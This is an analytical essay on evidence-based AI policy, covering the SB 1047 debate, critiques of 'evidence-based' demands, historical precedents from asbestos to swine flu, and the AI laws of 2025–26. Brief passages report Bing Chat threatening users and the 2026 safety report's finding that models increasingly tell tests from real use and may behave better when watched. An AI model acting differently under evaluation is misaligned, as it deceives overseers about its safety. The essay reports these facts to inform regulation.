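The most influential critic was Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. In a letter of 7 August, she told Wiener that his bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models had caused mass casualties or helped to make weapons. She also argued that the science of testing was too young, because developers had no standard evaluation that could confirm whether a system could cause a critical harm.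 Yet the bill, she objected, would make them liable based on guidance that didn't exist yet.

Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats made the same argument to Newsom, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported.

To support her claim that evidence was lacking, Lofgren cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on models that anyone can download. They found existing research insufficient to establish how much such models add to the risk of bioweapons or cyberattacks. This supports her claim as worded, but a shortage of research is a weak reason to think the risk is small.

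In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the risks were tangible. He gave the example of a cyberattack that shuts down the electric grid, and OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their models. The legislature was also considering some thirty other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes and discrimination, so SB 1047 didn't have to cover everything. He also thought that legislators who wait for complete standards will never legislate.

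He made the stronger case in the first exchange, although his evidence came from tests and extrapolation rather than actual harm. The second exchange is more evenly balanced. The EU did legislate before its technical standards were ready, and had to postpone its hiring rules as a result. But its standard-setters, unlike California's, had a law to work towards.

Which AI harms are "demonstrable" is also more disputed than Lofgren implied. She treated discrimination as an established harm, but Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, saw no massive evidence of it and dismissed action against it as a solution in search of a problem. The demand for evidence can therefore also be used to oppose action on the harms that Lofgren wanted legislators to put first.

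After legislators amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for its core. But they welcomed two of its process rules, whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements, and saw the reporting as a way to learn about the models' "true risks". To stop people from making weapons with AI, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools. That is sensible for a pathogen, which needs a laboratory and materials, but someone attacking a power grid needs little more than a computer.

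Critics also worried about open models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer who had done the proper safety tests could still be liable for what someone else later made from the model. He had some grounds for this, because the bill kept the original developer responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, about nine times the computation DeepSeek used for V3's main training run. The developer only had to take reasonable care, but it was unclear what that would mean for a model that strangers could modify. Lofgren was less accurate about the "kill switch", because, as Wiener pointed out, developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

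In August, the technology trade group NetChoice (2024) published a coalition letter whose signatories raised Brooks's objection in almost the same terms. They thought the bill's fundamental flaw was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

### What Newsom asked for

Newsom (2024) took a different position from Lofgren in his veto message, although people often group them together. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe", and he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That means studying where capabilities are heading, so he was asking for extrapolation from trends, the fourth of the five grades of evidence, and would have accepted a law before any harm had occurred.

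His other objections support opposite changes to the bill. He warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, which is a reason to cover more models. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. That is a reason to cover fewer models and sort them by use, but a law that did so would have missed attacks on a power grid, as the EU's first draft did.

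Newsom named work that could supply the missing analysis, including guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. Still, much of the raw material for a trajectory analysis is test results that sit inside a few companies. SB 1047 would have made those companies record the results and report their conclusions to the attorney general every year. By vetoing the whole bill, Newsom also gave up a source of the evidence he wanted. (The next year he signed a narrower bill, SB 53, built around disclosure.)

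### Marginal risk as a test

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, demanded more than either of them, arguing in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks "relative to existing computer systems". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him, Lofgren, Newsom and Helberg as voices in a loose coalition for "evidence-based AI policy".

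Marginal risk is the risk AI adds beyond what people could already cause without it. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of blacking out a region with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, and a 3% chance with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's marginal risk is one percentage point. This is a fair way to think about a harm, because a rule about chatbots can't remove the other two percentage points.

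SB 1047 already contained a version of the test. Its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill would have required each developer to apply this comparison to its own model, whereas Casado wanted the result before legislators passed any new law.

The test depends on what the model is compared with. If "existing computer systems" include last year's chatbots, ten successive models could each add half a point, five points in total, without any of them looking dangerous compared with the one before. The legislators avoided this problem by counting only information from sources "other than a covered model". Smaller models still counted as other sources, so a company could have defended its model by showing that anyone could get the same information from a smaller one.

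Someone also has to measure a model's marginal risk, and a direct way is to give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how far they get. Only the developer can allow such an experiment on an unreleased model. A government that must understand the marginal risk before acting therefore needs the cooperation of the companies it might regulate, and those companies have little reason to provide it quickly.

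Seventeen researchers, with Rishi Bommasani of Stanford as first author, took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They proposed that more committal policies should require stronger evidence of the risks they address. Sunstein had suggested much the same for risks in general. The researchers also set four milestones: a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a taxonomy of possible interventions, and a blueprint that matches responses to conditions.

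Casper and colleagues find it easy to agree with these milestones but think they are too vague to use. An existing database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone before Bommasani and his co-authors proposed it. Nobody could tell when the others had been reached, so a government could wait for them indefinitely.

### Why the existing evidence may be skewed

Casper and colleagues argue that a government relying on existing evidence will systematically overlook certain harms because of how people produce that evidence.

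Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

Researchers also study what they can measure. Crude insults against an ethnic group are easy to detect and train out of a model, but the model may still describe that group in subtly worse terms. Many tests of whether a model is harmless mostly measure its general capability. The record also looks good before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and those successes made engineers take warnings less seriously.

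The evidence also depends on who does the research. AI researchers are mostly English-speaking men from a handful of countries, so they are likely to notice harms that follow Western lines of race and gender before those that follow caste in India. When Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, they found far more concern with performance than with users' rights or ethics. Much of the funding comes from companies that regulation would affect, as it once did in tobacco research. Casper and colleagues add that Bommasani's article left out company ties for five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice-president at Meta. The article's website later carried a note that some affiliations were missing, without naming them.

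Those ties are worth knowing about, but they don't make the proposal wrong. The paper lists only biases that make AI look safer than it is, though others can make it look more dangerous. A company can profit from describing its model as frighteningly powerful, and a researcher who gets a model to do something alarming will find an audience more easily than one who tried and failed. A more cautious conclusion is that the published record is unreliable in both directions, which is still a good reason for a government to gather its own evidence.

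### Ignorance as a reason for process rules

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that ignorance of a risk affects the case for substantive rules and process rules differently. If nobody understands a risk, a government may have a legitimate reason to delay a ban on releasing certain models, since it could easily ban the wrong ones. But that ignorance is also a reason to require reporting now, because the reports reduce it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. A legislature can require the label without knowing which ingredients are harmful.

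They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds. If a threshold only triggers a duty to register, the worst outcome is that a harmless company fills in unnecessary forms.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell then set out fifteen objectives that don't depend on which risk turns out to be real:

- **Institutions:** a public institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems.
- **Documentation:** registration of frontier models, basic information about each model, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, computing resources, and shutdown procedures.
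- **Accountability:** access to these documents for authorities, with redacted copies for the public, and a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
- **Other practices:** labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

By a rough count, SB 1047 would have met eight of the fifteen and parts of several others. It would even have directed courts to consider whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. It also went further than they propose by requiring a company to have a working shutdown procedure, rather than only to document whatever procedure it has.

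They scored seven jurisdictions in February 2025, so the counts below predate most of the laws of 2025 and 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in whole or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
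| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The one objective that Canada, Britain and the United States met was the public institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents.

Bommasani's group and its critics disagree less than the paper's tone suggests. If policies that commit governments further should have stronger evidence behind them, a reporting duty that a legislature can repeal can rest on weaker evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted a registry and incident reports, but didn't specify how regulators should bring them about. The two sides still dispute whether governments should make disclosure compulsory now, though Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047, had already supported requiring some of it.

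### Are process rules cheap?

Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their objectives would burden developers. They argue that requiring documents burdens a company much less than limiting what it may do, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do even the most demanding items, such as risk assessments.

Estimates of compliance costs give some support to the claim that process rules are cheap. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected the duties on a high-risk system worth about €170,000 to cost its supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and outside verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the price. The EU's duties include substantive ones, so the paperwork alone should cost less. For a frontier model the proportion is probably smaller still. In a hypothetical case, ten people employed at $400,000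 a year each solely to comply with SB 1047 would cost 4% of the computing bill for the cheapest covered model. The same expense would ruin a start-up, so the claim holds only if a threshold exempts small developers.

Besides the paperwork, documenting dangers creates legal risk for companies. Lawyers routinely advise them not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer may find the document. Ford lost a famous case over its Pinto partly because of what its employees had recorded. Casper and colleagues use this to explain why documentation has to be compulsory. If a company must record a danger and a court may read the record, the company has a strong motive to deal with the danger.

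This is a good argument, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that process rules have little downside. The documents change behaviour because they expose the company to lawsuits. A court that compares one developer's precautions with another's will also end up deciding which precautions are good enough, which turns the process rule into a substantive one. A developer might then copy whatever its largest rival does, even where something else would be safer. Process rules may well be worth having anyway, but their downside is more than paperwork.

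Their reply to the second objection, that reporting duties are a slippery slope to heavier regulation, is stronger. Reports lead to restrictions only if legislators read them and are persuaded, and it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses. The objection has some force when legislators react to one alarming report without asking how typical it is, but legislators without reports react to newspaper stories, which are no more typical.

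The bigger danger is probably that the duties become a formality, as environmental impact assessment often did. The fifteen objectives include an institute to study the risks, but nothing requires anyone to act on a bad report.

### The evidence dilemma

Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the letter in support of SB 1047, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by about a hundred experts from many countries. Its January 2025 edition describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared and make some harms impossible to prevent, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. The report mentions two ways to soften the dilemma. One is to decide in advance which measures will follow when new evidence of a risk appears, which amounts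 to a conditional rule. The other is to require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

The February 2026 edition restates the dilemma as one of speed. Capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. The edition now describes the danger of acting early as entrenching measures that don't work. This is closer to Collingridge's concern, and it leaves more room for early rules that legislators can revise.

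The 2026 edition also gives reasons to doubt that mandatory testing will resolve the dilemma. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it is being tested, the results will make it look safer than it is, even if the law makes developers report every test they run. Process rules therefore also need to require monitoring and incident reports after release.

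### Who brings evidence to regulators

Companies that sincerely call for evidence-based policy might be expected to supply evidence when a government asks. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this using public comments to US federal agencies. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against 101 comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

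A business comment of average length cited about four sources. Universities cited between nine and ten, civil society groups and government bodies about nine, trade associations between six and seven, and individuals two or three. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

About 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 made 55% of such citations. Those 38 included more civil society groups than companies.

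Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses are not overwhelming regulators with technical material, at least not through public comments. They also see a deep conflict between the companies' calls for evidence and how little evidence the companies cite, and suggest that the calls may be a delaying tactic.

The numbers are consistent with that suspicion but don't prove it. The researchers counted citations without judging the quality of the sources or what commenters used them to argue. They also couldn't tell whether the comments influenced regulators. They mention a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Counting citations also misses the evidence that matters most in the dispute over SB 1047. A regulator could learn more from a company's unpublished tests of its next model than from a hundred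 articles, but commenters can't cite those tests until the company publishes them.

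## What late regulation and false alarms cost in earlier cases

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two other scholars how California should govern frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. They take no position on any bill, but they argue that governments should count modelling, simulation, adversarial tests and comparison with earlier technologies as evidence, as well as harm already observed. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm.

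That prediction was reliable because physicists had measured fission in the laboratory and could calculate what a bomb would release. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that nobody has a comparable theory of AI. So the example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but not that predictions about AI are. To argue that they are, Bommasani and colleagues rely on test results and history.

### Six precedents

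Engineers built the early internet for a small community of users who trusted one another. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, but the network's weaknesses remained, and they were very hard to remove once businesses had moved online. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices persist and that the chance to influence them doesn't last.

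This illustrates Collingridge's dilemma well, but nobody knows how much the missed chance cost. The California report gives a figure of "millions of dollars annually", but its next sentence puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither figure accounts for what people would have lost if stricter security had slowed the internet's spread.

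Casper and colleagues also cite tobacco, where companies hid what they knew. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for publicity that stressed doubt. The US Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous", while a bill in South Dakota would have required a skull and crossbones.

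American lung cancer deaths rose from about 18,000 in 1950 to 41,000 in 1962. Most of those who died had started smoking long before the 1950 studies, so a rule passed that year would have saved few of them by 1962. The benefit of regulating smoking takes decades to appear. *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths in the United States* (Holford et al., 2014) estimates that smoking killed 17.7 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million early deaths.

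The oil companies' climate research is more relevant to AI because the evidence was a projection. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming, mostly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. So a projection can be good enough to act on, and the people who have it may have reasons to play it down. Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders to check what AI companies say about their own risks, though they stress that they aren't accusing AI companies of having the oil companies' motives.

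The other three precedents are successes. American regulators re-evaluate pesticides as evidence changes and grant emergency exemptions so that farmers don't lose a crop. Builders still build houses under codes that specify even the height of a stair. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, and the country's road safety agency credits them with saving more than 8,900 lives a year. These rules show that an industry can do well under regulation. But all three responded to injuries that people had already seen, so they provide little evidence about regulating early.

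### Asbestos: a hundred years from warning to ban

The European Environment Agency begins its account of asbestos in 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined it under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. In 1930 two government inspectors reported that about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers had scarred lungs. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931, but the rules left out most people who handled asbestos outside factories, such as builders. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, quote Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, who wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly missed".

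In 1960, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears several decades after exposure. Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos, the last type in use, until 1998, and the EU followed a year later. One London surgeon breathed asbestos dust from damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under his hospital and died of mesothelioma at 47. His family won £1.15 million in 2000. More than 2,000 people a year still die of the disease in Great Britain.

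*The Precautionary Principle*, by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, quotes a Dutch estimate from Gee and Greenberg. If the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have avoided some 34,000 victims and 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in costs such as compensation. The estimate doesn't deduct the value of asbestos as fireproofing or the cost of substitutes in 1965, but even a generous deduction would probably leave a large loss.

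The government had ample evidence for most of that century. In terms of the five grades, harm had been observed by 1898 and measured by 1930. Someone can therefore want regulators to wait for demonstrated harm without defending what happened next.

### Leaded petrol: permission to wait and see

Leaded petrol is a harder case because the harm to the public was still a forecast when experts first warned of it. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery making tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. The Surgeon General called a conference the next May. Many experts there warned about the effects on public health, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), and an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would come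 on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, in cars that could run on nothing else, before the government noticed.

A government committee then studied drivers and garage workers for several months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that the danger might grow if leaded petrol became widespread, and it asked for the research to continue. For decades, almost everyone who continued it worked in the industry or was paid by it, including Kehoe, whose findings led to the mistaken exposure limit. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution.

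The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its first rules to cut lead in petrol in 1973, 48 years after the conference. Emissions peaked around that time, when cars in the United States and Europe released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead from petrol had cost Americans alive in 2015 a total of 824 million IQ points, or between two and three each on average.

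Nobody in 1925 could have measured that effect, so the committee's decision to wait and learn was not absurd. Gans's model might support it, since the harm could be detected only through wide use. But the committee made nobody responsible for the learning, so regulators learned very little from half a century of use until independent scientists began to measure lead.

### Drugs that arrived late

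The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) observed that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are harder to see and come later. With medicines the reverse is often true, because a patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and may sue, but usually nobody, even the family, can tell that a patient died because a good drug wasn't yet on sale.

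In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs then fell from more than forty a year to about sixteen. He found no sign that the missing drugs would have been worse than the rest, and estimated the net loss to patients at 5 to 10% of what they spent on drugs.

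Critics replied that the law explained only part of the fall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain, which had milder rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Requiring proof of effectiveness also had benefits. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed about 3,400 products approved before 1962, it found more than a thousand of them ineffective.

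Estimates in lives are larger and less certain. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that the FDA's extra strictness prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade and that its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths. The sixfold range for deaths shows how much the estimate depends on which drugs are counted and how well they would have worked. For example, American critics of the FDA said that practolol, a heart drug already on sale in Britain, could save thousands of lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The critics were still right about the wider class of drugs, since trials around 1980 showed that related beta blockers save lives after a heart attack.

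Better evidence comes from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimate that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the new review deadlines. Much of the earlier delay evidently came from having too few reviewers, so anyone who proposes a licence for frontier models should probably first work out how many people will review the applications.

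### Golden Rice

People who think precaution kills often cite genetically modified crops. Golden Rice, which scientists engineered around 2000 to supply vitamin A, could prevent blindness and death among poor children. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because it did not have the crop. Using the same kind of reasoning as the economic models of waiting, they calculate that the delay made sense only if the government believed approval carried hidden costs of at least $199 million a year.

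The estimate assumes that the rice was ready, which is doubtful. The first version contained little of the nutrient, and researchers didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. Stone and Glover (2017), in *Disembedding grain*, report that breeders in the Philippines then struggled to match the yields of ordinary rice, and they don't mainly blame activists or regulators. The Philippines approved cultivation in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. Opposition has clearly done some harm, especially since the US National Academies concluded in 2016 that the engineered crops on sale were no riskier to eat than conventional ones. But nobody can say how many of the 1.4 million years were lost because of that opposition.

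### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume on precaution described fourteen cases of ignored warnings and none of needless regulation. The agency had asked industry for examples of the latter, but according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, it found none strong enough to include. Maynard, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a journal review of the volume, called this "a very odd statement". He asked how anyone could later find out that a drug would have been harmless if regulators had stopped it because of a worrying laboratory result.

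Hansen and Tickner tried again in the 2013 volume with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books critical of health scares. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science had shown with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist.

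| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

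The four false alarms all happened in the United States. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it feared a blight, which then did much less damage than expected. In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though the mechanism doesn't seem to apply to humans. The FDA stopped approving food irradiation for most of two decades, although irradiation kills dangerous bacteria and turned out to be safe for consumers. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.

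Swine flu was the only one of the four that killed people. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and according to a popular theory, virulent strains return every sixty or seventy years. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and they had some reason to, because in 1957 a pandemic had spread faster than the vaccine. President Ford chose to "gamble on the side of caution".

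About 40 million people had been vaccinated when doctors began to see more cases than usual of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the government suspended the programme. The pandemic never came. The programme cost more than $100 million, and the 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost about the same amount. Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists believed at the time. Still, Collingridge advised choosing options that are easier to correct, and a stockpile would have been easier to correct than injections, which can't be undone.

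Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms in 88 cases and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" and that fear of them is misplaced. The count can't support that conclusion, because 32 of the cases are unsettled. If all 32 concerned harmless products that regulators had restricted, there would be 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. Their test also makes it very hard to show that a product is harmless. They mention that the UN's cancer research agency has put only one substance in its class of probable non-carcinogens.

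The definition also excludes rules that respond to a real danger but do more harm than good, as Peltzman claimed the 1962 drug law did. It excludes the MMR scare too, in which parents refused the vaccine but governments kept recommending it. Two of the four cases, the extra corn and the vaccinations, were crash programmes, so they provide little evidence about the losses from restricting a technology.

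In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, calls the 2013 volume highly political and objects that it treats the safety of genetically modified crops as unsettled. The second complaint is fair, and some of the other verdicts are also questionable. For instance, the table lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the FDA regards it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could check.

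Their work does show, more narrowly, that people who collected examples of needless regulation listed mostly risks that were real or undecided, even though they had every reason to pick good examples. That is a reason to distrust such lists, including any about AI.

### What the comparisons can show for AI

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* explains that each case study in the 2001 volume had to start with the first credible scientific warning and then describe what regulators did about it, whereas most histories of ignored warnings start with a disaster and look back for the warning. The agency chose the topics for the 2013 volume with its advisers' help and gave each one to people who had already studied it at length. This is a sensible way to learn why governments respond slowly, but it can't show how often warnings are right, because nobody starts from a warning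 about something that turned out to be harmless. To find that out, researchers would have to collect every serious warning from a past decade and follow each one up.

The cases also differed greatly in the evidence available at the time, and that evidence determines which of them are relevant to Brooks's claim that rules for things that don't exist yet are pointless.

| Case | First credible warning | Evidence at the time | First rule | Years between |
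|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | Injured workers | 1931 | 33 |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925 | Poisoned factory workers, with harm to the public extrapolated | 1973 | 48 |
| Smoking, US | 1950 | Higher cancer rates among smokers | 1966 | 16 |
| CFC gases, US | 1974 | Chemical theory | 1978 | 4 |
| Gene splicing, US | 1974 | Biological theory | 1976 | 2 |
| Swine flu, US | 1976 | One outbreak and theories about flu cycles | 1976 | Under 1 |

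With asbestos and smoking, governments delayed acting after harm had been observed. Both cases support Musk's complaint that companies hide things and governments are slow, but someone can accept that complaint and still agree with Brooks. The last three cases are a better test of Brooks's view because governments acted before anyone had seen the harm they feared. Leaded petrol falls between these two groups.

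In 1974 two chemists calculated that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays four years later, before anyone had measured ozone loss that could be attributed to them. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on a treaty in 1987. Slides by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts.

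With gene splicing, by contrast, regulators acted before any harm had appeared. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, in case they created a dangerous microbe. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict safety guidelines in 1976. The feared microbes never appeared, and the agency began to relax its guidelines within three years. The rules had slowed some research, but biotechnology still flourished.

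Early action based on theory was right for CFCs, unnecessary but not very burdensome for gene splicing, and harmful for swine flu. Three hand-picked cases can't show how often early action succeeds, but they are evidence against the view that a rule is pointless until the harm has appeared. The gases, the experiments and the virus all existed, and regulators could name them, so none of these cases supports writing detailed rules for an AI system that nobody can describe.

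Speed is the other big difference. Bommasani and colleagues note that the United States took almost a decade to require seat belts, and think that society has only a fraction of that time for AI. They are right about how fast the technology changes, but many AI harms will also show up much sooner than those of asbestos and lead, which did so much damage partly because the injuries took decades to appear. If someone used a model to black out a region, people would know within hours. Regulators would have evidence much sooner than the factory inspectors did, but only once the damage was happening. Leaded petrol is a better guide to slower harms, such as any harm to a child from years of talking to a chatbot, and somebody would need to start measuring those now.

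## The laws of 2025 and 2026: which harms they target

On 29 September 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which binds the developers of the most powerful AI models, to guard against disasters that have not yet happened. On 13 October he signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, after several parents had blamed such products for their children's suicides.

Other American AI laws from 2025 and 2026 divide in much the same way. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, while the federal Take It Down Act covers fake and stolen intimate images. The table compares five measures.

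| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (federal) | Someone publishes an intimate image without the person's consent, whether real or AI-made | Don't publish it; platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; federal fines for platforms | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms |
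| SB 243 (California) | A company offers a companion chatbot | Have a protocol for suicidal users; disclose that it is AI; remind children to take breaks | Users who suffer harm can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | January 2026 |
| Privacy agency rules on automated decisions (California) | A business lets software replace human judgement in a decision such as a firing | Warn the worker beforehand; offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human | About $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 if intentional | January 2027 |
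| SB 53 (California) | A developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

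### Harms that people had reported

The Take It Down Act follows Brooks's advice closely because it targets an act. It covers "non-consensual intimate visual depictions", including both real photographs and deepfakes, as Ms. Magazine's *How the Take It Down Act Tackles Nonconsensual Deepfake Porn* explains. A victim who asks a platform to remove a picture doesn't have to prove whether software made it, and Congress won't have to rewrite the law when image generators change.

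The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* reports that members of the 2023–2024 Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills, none with that level of support, and suggests that this bill drew more because the harm it targeted was highly visible and emotive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Blueprint to Passing AI and Social Media Regulations* (Tutor, 2025) takes the bill's quick passage as proof that targeted AI rules needn't derail innovation.

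The Take It Down Act moved quickly, from introduction in June 2024 to signature in May 2025. But a Reddit user was already posting fake pornographic videos of actresses in late 2017, so Congress took seven and a half years to respond to an obvious harm that almost nobody defends. States were faster, and the digital rights group EFF counts 48 with their own laws against distributing such images.

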